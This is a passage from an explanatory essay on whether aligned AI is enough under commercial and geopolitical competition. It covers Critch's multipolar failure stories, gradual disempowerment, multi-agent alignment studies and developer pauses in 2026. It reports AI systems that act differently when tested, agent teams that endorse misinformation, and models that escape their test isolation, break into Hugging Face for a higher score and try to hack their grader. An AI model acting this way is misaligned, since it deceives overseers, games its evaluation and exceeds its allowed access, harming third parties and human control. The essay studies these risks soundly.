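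Research can serve both profit and safety, as RLHF did, so profitable work isn't necessarily useless for safety. A better test is whether anyone would pay for work on problems that customers don't know about, such as the hidden problems that worry Dai.

Companies can also influence what other researchers study. Smart and colleagues note that Anthropic published influential work saying language models should be helpful, honest and harmless, and that many researchers now adopt these or other ready-made values with little question. Helpfulness benefits customers as well as society, so researchers could easily mistake a commercial preference for a neutral scientific goal. But Smart and colleagues surveyed how papers treat values, not who funded the work, so their survey can't show how much company money influences the field's direction.

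Public funding can support research that has no immediate customer. Smart and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme at the UK AI Security Institute. If the critic is right, programmes like this are most useful when they pay for work that companies would not do on their own.

### What customers can notice

Defenders of commercial alignment reply that customers also want honest and reliable products. A business cannot use an AI agent that invents invoices or pretends to have fixed a program, so a developer can charge more for one that doesn't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models this price premium. If the defenders are right, the market pays for part of alignment, and competition can improve alignment as well as worsen it.

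How large that part is depends on what customers can detect. Suppose a developer gains *g* by leaving a fault in its product, customers notice the fault with probability *d*, and the developer loses *L* if they do. Leaving the fault in pays whenever

*g* > *dL*.

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 20, the developer gains by fixing a fault only when customers have more than a 5% chance of noticing it. This is true even if the fault's harm to the public is much greater than 20.

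Customers can usually notice code that doesn't run, wrong answers they can check and tasks that an agent leaves unfinished. They are much less likely to notice a death toll that is wrong by two, or advice that is slightly too agreeable. Guarantees can help when a buyer can't check a claim before paying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared simulated markets of AI sellers that relied on reputation alone with markets that also used *warrants*, a form of guarantee. With warrants, deception nearly disappeared even when the sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis, and both sellers and buyers did better. But in a price war, deception returned to about the same level as in the reputation-only markets.

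Some faults survive because customers like them. The people who tried the new GPT-4o could see how it talked to them, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it. In the formula, *L* would be negative for a fault like this, so the more often customers noticed it, the more reason the developer would have to keep it. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because of user feedback. Customers may be better at rejecting extreme flattery than a milder kind that keeps them coming back.

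Other faults mainly hurt people who aren't customers. Someone who uses an AI to write popular posts may be happy with the result even if the posts mislead thousands of readers. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated false information among the five most severe AI risks of the next five years. Developers have little commercial reason to correct this harm unless courts or regulators make them or their users pay for it.

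Buyers are also badly placed to detect a model that only appears to be aligned. Anthropic's hope of a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer, depends on somebody being able to tell which developer is safer. The European Parliament relied on Anthropic's own claim, and even a careful trial might not have shown whether it was true. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour accordingly. A customer who tests such a model before buying it may see only its best behaviour.

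## If every AI served its own principal, could competition still harm everyone?

Some critics think that even if developers overcame these problems and every AI served its own principal faithfully, competition between the principals could still harm everyone. Two loyal lawyers can drag out a dispute until their fees exceed the sum their clients were fighting over, and making the lawyers more loyal would not help. Defenders of narrow alignment reply that a loyal and capable adviser would foresee the harm and help its principal avoid it.

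### The Production Web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out even though no single person, company or machine causes it. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result no matter which people or machines carry out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of the meal than to talk one person out of it.

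In the *Production Web* story, companies adopt AI software that manages their staff, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, replace almost all their workers and sell people goods at very low prices. Regulators lose track of how the companies operate, and even worried directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

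Critch then varies the roles in the scenario. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate rather than lose business to digital currencies, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. The fastest version begins with programs that make deals and earn digital currency, and within a year robots are building 100,000 free houses a day. In every version, faster producers displace slower ones and people lose control step by step. Critch calls the competitive pressure a control loop because it keeps pushing the economy toward automation, whichever company or bank goes first.

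If Critch is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. People would also have to reduce the pressure to compete, or find more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch called fixing individual AIs and changing how companies compete complementary and "arguably necessary".

### Would an aligned chief executive allow it?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that the AI systems in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they don't pursue the goals of their own users or owners. Christiano read the stories the same way, and asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximise production for its own sake. He argued that if food and oxygen were running out, an AI that served people would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to build factories. Long before then, he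 added, an aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading.

Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of an AI that obeyed it. At first, the automated chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that its decisions are what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. He sees this as a failure of bargaining between the boards.

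Christiano thought this AI would be badly misaligned. He said a system that keeps people happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

The two were partly using the word differently. Christiano was asking whether a system is aligned, whereas Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and considers it unsafe to round a number near 1 up to 1. He gave the example of 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times. If an AI had a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, and its errors were independent, the chance of getting a million decisions right would be

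0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

But this counts any mistake as a failure. An assistant that buys apples instead of oranges once in 10,000 errands is still good. Small errors are dangerous if one of them could be fatal, or if they all push in the same direction and nobody corrects them. Critch's story is an example of the second case, because competition always pushes the boards toward speed.

One reader thought the disagreement might depend on how hard the AI is to correct. If a small team could correct it in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned at first, as Critch supposes. If correcting it took a large share of the effort that went into training it, the problem would look much more like the one Christiano studies.

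Christiano's reply also treats the terrible ending as evidence that the AIs were not serving their principals. A commenter in a later debate pointed out that this doesn't follow, because one person's wishes can conflict. A director may want a safe future but also want to avoid conflict and keep believing that all is well. An AI could satisfy the director's immediate wishes in a way that leads to the director's death. Developers could train AIs to give priority to the wishes people would endorse on reflection, but then the AIs' wisdom would come partly from the developers' choice and not from loyalty alone.

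### The price of keeping human values

Critch worries that companies with no goal except acquiring more resources will outcompete those that spend some of their resources on people. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. Suppose the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and another person reinvests 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is even smaller, because the person keeps

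10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 69%

of their original share. Taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Christiano concluded that competition of this kind is too weak to matter unless alignment itself turns out to be expensive.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early stages. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A comes to care only about efficiency, and the change is too subtle for the leaders of either culture to intervene. This group makes A more productive, so B encourages a similar group to keep up. Eventually the two groups dominate the cultures they came from.

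Christiano asked why people who care only about power would do better than people who invest just as shrewdly but want the proceeds for human ends. Critch thought simple goals, such as producing more, would be easier to bargain over than complicated ones, such as protecting human values. The efficiency-minded groups in A and B could then cooperate with each other better than A and B could. He was drawing on Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

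This is the weakest part of Critch's argument. Christiano pointed out that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business to one that charged for them. Critch replied that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that only shows that companies can make deals, and loyal AIs acting for people could make deals too.

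### The two-player game with loyal delegates

Kosoy suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to AIs that were aligned but not yet cooperative. Such an AI would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its peers would do the same. She found it plausible that solving alignment would solve most of the cooperation problem, but said the question needed more research.

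The game between developers A and B, in which each does better by hurrying, can test this idea. Suppose A and B now leave the choice to perfectly loyal AIs that understand the game and make no mistakes.

| | B's AI is careful | B's AI is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A's AI is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A's AI is hasty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both AIs still hurry, and each developer gets 1. The AIs can predict this result and warn their principals about it, but neither can improve on it alone. If A's AI chose to be careful for the sake of the common good while B's hurried, A would get 0.

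Now suppose the AIs can sign an enforceable agreement to be careful, which takes effect only if both sign. Without it, both hurry as before.

| | B's AI signs | B's AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A's AI signs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A's AI refuses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If A's AI signs, A gains an extra 2 when B's AI also signs and loses nothing when it doesn't. The AIs are as loyal as before, but they now produce the better outcome for both developers instead of the worse one.

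Critch is therefore right that loyalty is not enough, and Kosoy is right that loyal AIs would cooperate if they had the means. They differ on how likely AIs are to get those means. The principals have to let their AIs sign an agreement, and somebody has to detect cheating and impose a penalty greater than 1, the amount a cheat would gain. Capable AIs could help with negotiation and detection, but a court or government would still have to enforce the penalty. In Critch's story, the boards never reach an agreement, so there is nothing to enforce.

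Christiano's argument that human values are only a small competitive disadvantage would change the first table instead. If a careful developer lost only a little to a hasty rival, its payoff might be 2 rather than 0. A developer facing a hasty rival would then do better by being careful, so the two developers would no longer get stuck both hurrying, though each would still prefer to be the only one hurrying.

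An agreement between loyal AIs might also harm people whom neither AI represents. Two companies' AIs could agree to fix prices, which would benefit both companies at their customers' expense. Antitrust law, which is an obstacle to a deal between Critch's boards, exists partly to prevent such harm. A price-fixing deal would serve both companies but fall short of social alignment, which would count the customers' interests too.

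### How many parties have to agree?

Another participant in the debate thought an agreement to slow down was likely because only a few parties would have to make it. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion and China one of more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion, so a few governments could force everyone else to slow down too. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about the danger, they would tell the leaders that racing could kill them along with everyone else. These governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He conceded that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

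Critch was less confident. In 2021 he personally estimated a 10% or higher chance that two or more cultures would race until humanity died out this century, and no more than about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world.

Another objection was that aligned AIs could still cause a catastrophe through incompetence. In Critch's story *Flash War*, two countries each prepare to retaliate automatically with overwhelming force, and a faulty warning system starts a war that kills everyone. One reader adapted the story to AIs that are mostly aligned but bad at strategy. They sincerely believe that threatening automatic retaliation will keep their country safe, and they persuade its leaders. The war then moves too fast for the leaders to intervene. These AIs would still be aligned in Christiano's sense.

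The reply was that an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast such a danger. But leaders might wrongly assume that a system that excels at many other tasks is also good at preventing wars, especially if they are rushing to deploy it. The example therefore counts against the view that loyalty is enough, though it is also a reason to test how well AIs handle conflict before giving them power.

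### Gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower way for people to lose control. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and decisions. If machines outcompete people in almost every role, that dependence disappears. This can happen without any AI seeking power or a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

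In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over business decisions. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, and it may come to rely on an AI bureaucracy that is efficient but leaves no room for democratic participation. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. Ideas that make people unproductive used to put the groups holding them at a disadvantage, but this check weakens once the economy can do without human workers. These losses reinforce each other. For example, people with little economic power have less influence on the state, so they can do less to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the decline to become effectively irreversible.

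*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, argues that the most convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. People who lost their wages would still have income from their capital, which AI could invest for them. If AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax it. AIs might produce most culture, but people with money would still decide what to buy.

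The critique also asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if their AIs were aligned. Truthful advisers would warn them, and only a few dozen people, dealing with each other repeatedly, would have to coordinate. The critique's author guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

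This reply is strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no capital. The critique accepts that ordinary market competition could remove most people's influence without a coup. AIs might then serve their principals faithfully, while most people would not be the principal of any AI that mattered. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* could not tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get an AI aligned to them, or think that even this would not be enough. Giving everyone a capable representative might solve the first problem, but solving the second would also require ways for people to make and enforce agreements.

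The critique includes an attempt at a stronger version, in which about 20 companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for different customers. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Others want to hear the truth, but they use AI more cautiously and become less competitive. Customers mostly get what they ask for, but the AIs also devote a growing share of the economy to their own projects, which have no value to people, so the scenario still depends on some misalignment.

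Gradual change might leave time to respond. The critique suggests that people will understand the problem better once it begins, and that millions of AIs could work on fixing any remaining misalignment. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the feedback, the longer people waited, the less power they would have to respond.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios like this one, in which feedback loops only push society closer to catastrophe, leave out serious resistance. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technologies. Expectations alone can cause upheaval, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that makes it fail. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect extremely advanced AI.

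This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but resistance might fail. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and in this scenario employers no longer do. People could resist more effectively while the economy still depended on them.

### What groups of AI agents do

Researchers have begun to test whether aligned behaviour survives when AIs work in groups. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) discusses four such studies and notes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies can therefore show how today's models behave in groups, but not how perfectly loyal AIs would behave.

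The most relevant study is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), by a team based mostly at Anthropic. The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built from the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the AI had to advise a business, for example on how a regional bank could increase its profits. The researchers based these ten tasks on real cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In each team, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them.

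The other two tasks involved software. In one, a news recommender could get more views by promoting false stories. In the other, a system decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

Another AI model scored the business proposals for commercial value and for how well they followed ethical principles from the published constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on commercial value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, which was rated from 1 to 7. The ethics gap was partly because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. In a task about expanding a social media business, for example, the single agents averaged 6.53 and the teams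 3.41.

People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38. The AI grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger difference.

Dividing up the work seems to have caused much of the trouble. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing the agents who raised them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent, whose own algorithm was more balanced, approved it. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap.

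A newer model did close most of it in two of the three settings. Here is how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, both the single agents and the teams behaved better with the newer model, but the gap between them did not change. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with another Claude model, Sonnet 4, but no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the teamwork instructions.

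Critch can cite the news task, where a better model did not make the team behave as well as the individual. Christiano and Kosoy can cite the other two settings, where most of the apparent group problem disappeared when the model improved.

The study also measured alignment with the developer's principles, not with the client's wishes. The teams were less aligned with the developer but more aligned with the user, because they better served the clients' goal of profit. Because all the agents in a team worked for the same client, the experiment did not test the competition between principals that drives the Production Web.

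Conformity can also change how a group behaves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They created groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent learned what the others thought and then picked a side. The probability that it picked the first opinion closely followed

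*P* = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. *β* is how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias toward the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the opinion its model leans toward about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the opposite opinion, the agent picks the one its model leans toward only about 6% of the time, so the majority persists. A group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against if they conform strongly and their own leaning is weak.

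With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition. On a question about how to classify gender, evenly divided groups always settled on the same side, but groups that started with 90% on the other side almost always stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups settled on renewable energy regardless of their starting split.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that a small number of hostile agents could permanently change a group's opinion. But in their example on gender, they added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, which made the newcomers 41% of the total. The group did keep its new opinion after the newcomers left. In this study, "aligned" means only that agents follow their model's default opinion, which may not be what anyone wants or what is good for people. The experiment shows that a group can behave differently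 from its members, but it does not show loyal agents harming their principals.

### From parts to wholes

Großmann concludes from such studies that alignment "does not compose". Even if each AI meets its specification, the group may not, and an aligned group may still do harm when it encounters other groups, institutions and changing incentives. Developers would therefore have to establish alignment again at each level. Großmann still considers alignment research useful for controlling risk, but thinks societies should also watch for harm after deployment and keep somebody accountable for what each AI does.

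The argument shows that loyal AIs are not guaranteed to work well as a group, since a whole can lack a property that all its parts have. It does not show how often they would fail. People with good intentions also form bad organisations, but they use contracts, laws and elections to make better ones, and capable AIs might help them do so. Großmann also cites an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents shared a cooperative goal but could talk privately. Some began to pursue conflicting goals, which reduced the group's performance, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do so.

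Großmann also gives an everyday example that does not require anyone's AI to be disloyal. Public bodies accept comments, applications and legal filings from anybody, and they can cope because each submission takes time to prepare. An AI assistant can write hundreds quickly. Each user may gain from sending more, but together they can overwhelm the office that reads them, so that even people with urgent cases have to wait. A fee or a limit on submissions might clear the queue, but making the assistants more loyal would not.

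## What have developers done when safety and competition conflicted?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work for safety reasons while their rivals carried on. A company that fears losing the race has reason to be reluctant to do this alone. But Anthropic has long argued that a company can hold back somewhat and still compete, and that its competitors will copy its restraint.

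### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this theory the "race to the top". He accepts that competition can push companies to cut corners, but he thinks a careful and successful developer can also use it to encourage safer practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Competitors have a reason to match good practices because those practices attract talented people. Published risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry.

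When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei says the theory does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that a company can do more to improve its rivals' behavior if it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

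Mowshowitz (2026) uses that footnote against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic could improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, it has less reason to lead. By leading, it draws them into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the first race does not justify the second, because even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

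Some safety practices spread between competitors. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that its new safety reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's policy had influenced its choice of which risks to track. However, a type of report is easier to copy than a practice that slows development, because a company can adopt it without falling behind.

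### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each danger, it sets two levels of capability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

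The framework also covers the case where a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then be riskier whatever it did, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. If it can rigorously confirm such a release, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and publish information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared.

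The reasoning behind the clause fits misuse better than loss of control. A terrorist who already has a rival developer's unguarded model may gain little from a second one. But if two AI systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop it from relaxing its safeguards where loss of control is the danger, if it judges the risk correctly.

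The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 5. OpenAI could go down to 6 but not to 5, and the rival could not use a similar clause to go lower because its safeguards are already weaker. Such clauses can therefore lead careful companies to lower their safeguards toward the level of the least careful one, but not below it.

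OpenAI kept this policy into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, and wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize such practices.

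The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, makes restraint depend on rivals in another way. If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and lacks a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The duty ends when Anthropic can make that argument or has used up its lead. If it had a two-month lead, it would have to wait up to two months, but this rule would not require any delay if it were level with its rivals.

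A narrow lead leaves little room for safety, as it does for the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rule based on the leader's advantage will seldom produce a long delay, however great the danger.

Companies defend such rules by arguing that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will take over, and the world may end up less safe. Amodei thinks that pausing all AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement rather than on what its rivals do.

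### A break-in, a petition and a pause

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publicly discussing a slowdown. On 3 June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should decide the rules. The next day Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

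In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking skills, which the company ran with some safeguards turned down. The models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were trying to get a higher score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training.

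At the end of the month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that companies and countries alike face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down on their own, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI progress.

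The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. Signatures soon rose to 1,224. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so their signatures are good evidence that decision-makers feel the pressure the theory describes, but weaker evidence that they cannot resist it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," but an executive who says this is also giving a reason not to stop. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

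The government had already shown that it could delay products. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model. These measures restricted access to finished models but did not slow the companies' development of new ones.

OpenAI then slowed its own development. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and had used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

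OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. These burdens are part of the alignment tax, and a company that accepts them would have reason to worry about a rival that does not.

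The pause was partial, as OpenAI continued training at a smaller scale and allowed some Astra work under stricter security. The *Preparedness Framework* had called for a halt only until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, so the company could decide when it had done enough. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing the model.

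Four days before OpenAI announced this pause, Anthropic had said that a pause on its own most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the two companies had swapped their usual roles and that neither was stopping.

OpenAI had its own reasons to pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but its written announcement listed the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its concern. Several senior people, including its head of safety systems, had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause.

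If Freedman is right, part of Amodei's theory holds even here, because a company that needs scarce researchers has to care what they think, whether or not a rival has set a better example. The pause also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm slows down when the danger is great enough, even while its rival races.

### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which he said a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery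 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He told other developers not to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, because similar but milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He wrote that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two would be valuable.

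His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and would need government support. The first step lets outsiders watch the race, but the steps that would slow the whole industry depend on other parties.

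In another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company adopted for research and deployment.

During that pause, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to apply safety controls in four layers and to accept audits. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps like his embedded evaluators. But the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI.

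The accord commits the main American rivals to the same promises, which no company could do alone. But it has no fine, which the common rule in the game between developers A and B relied on. The accord's audits may make carelessness easier to see, and the companies may fear embarrassment, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that each company would still gain as much as before from speeding up.

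OpenAI has since accepted that more is needed. In October it called for both joint action by companies and government measures "that shift incentives", and promised specific proposals on pacing soon (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

### Should a company set its own pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei is sincere. But he objects that Amodei would leave the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

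Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators are at Anthropic because the company lets them in. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light.

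Evaluators' pay is another difficulty. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the industry's backers pay evaluators that much, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. But many evaluators earning a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply to join the company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could make it harder for evaluators to move straight into jobs at the company. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. In his November essay, he proposed letting the government block the training or release of dangerous models, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause.

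These proposals would answer much of Karpf's objection if they became law. Until then, the companies can choose their evaluators and decide how to respond to an unwelcome report. An evaluator can publicize a broken promise, which matters to recruits and customers, but cannot force the company to keep it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that contain it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing AI capabilities to projects such as alignment. Customers could still use its existing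 models.

| Company and dates | What it paused or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen safeguards after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
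| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment |

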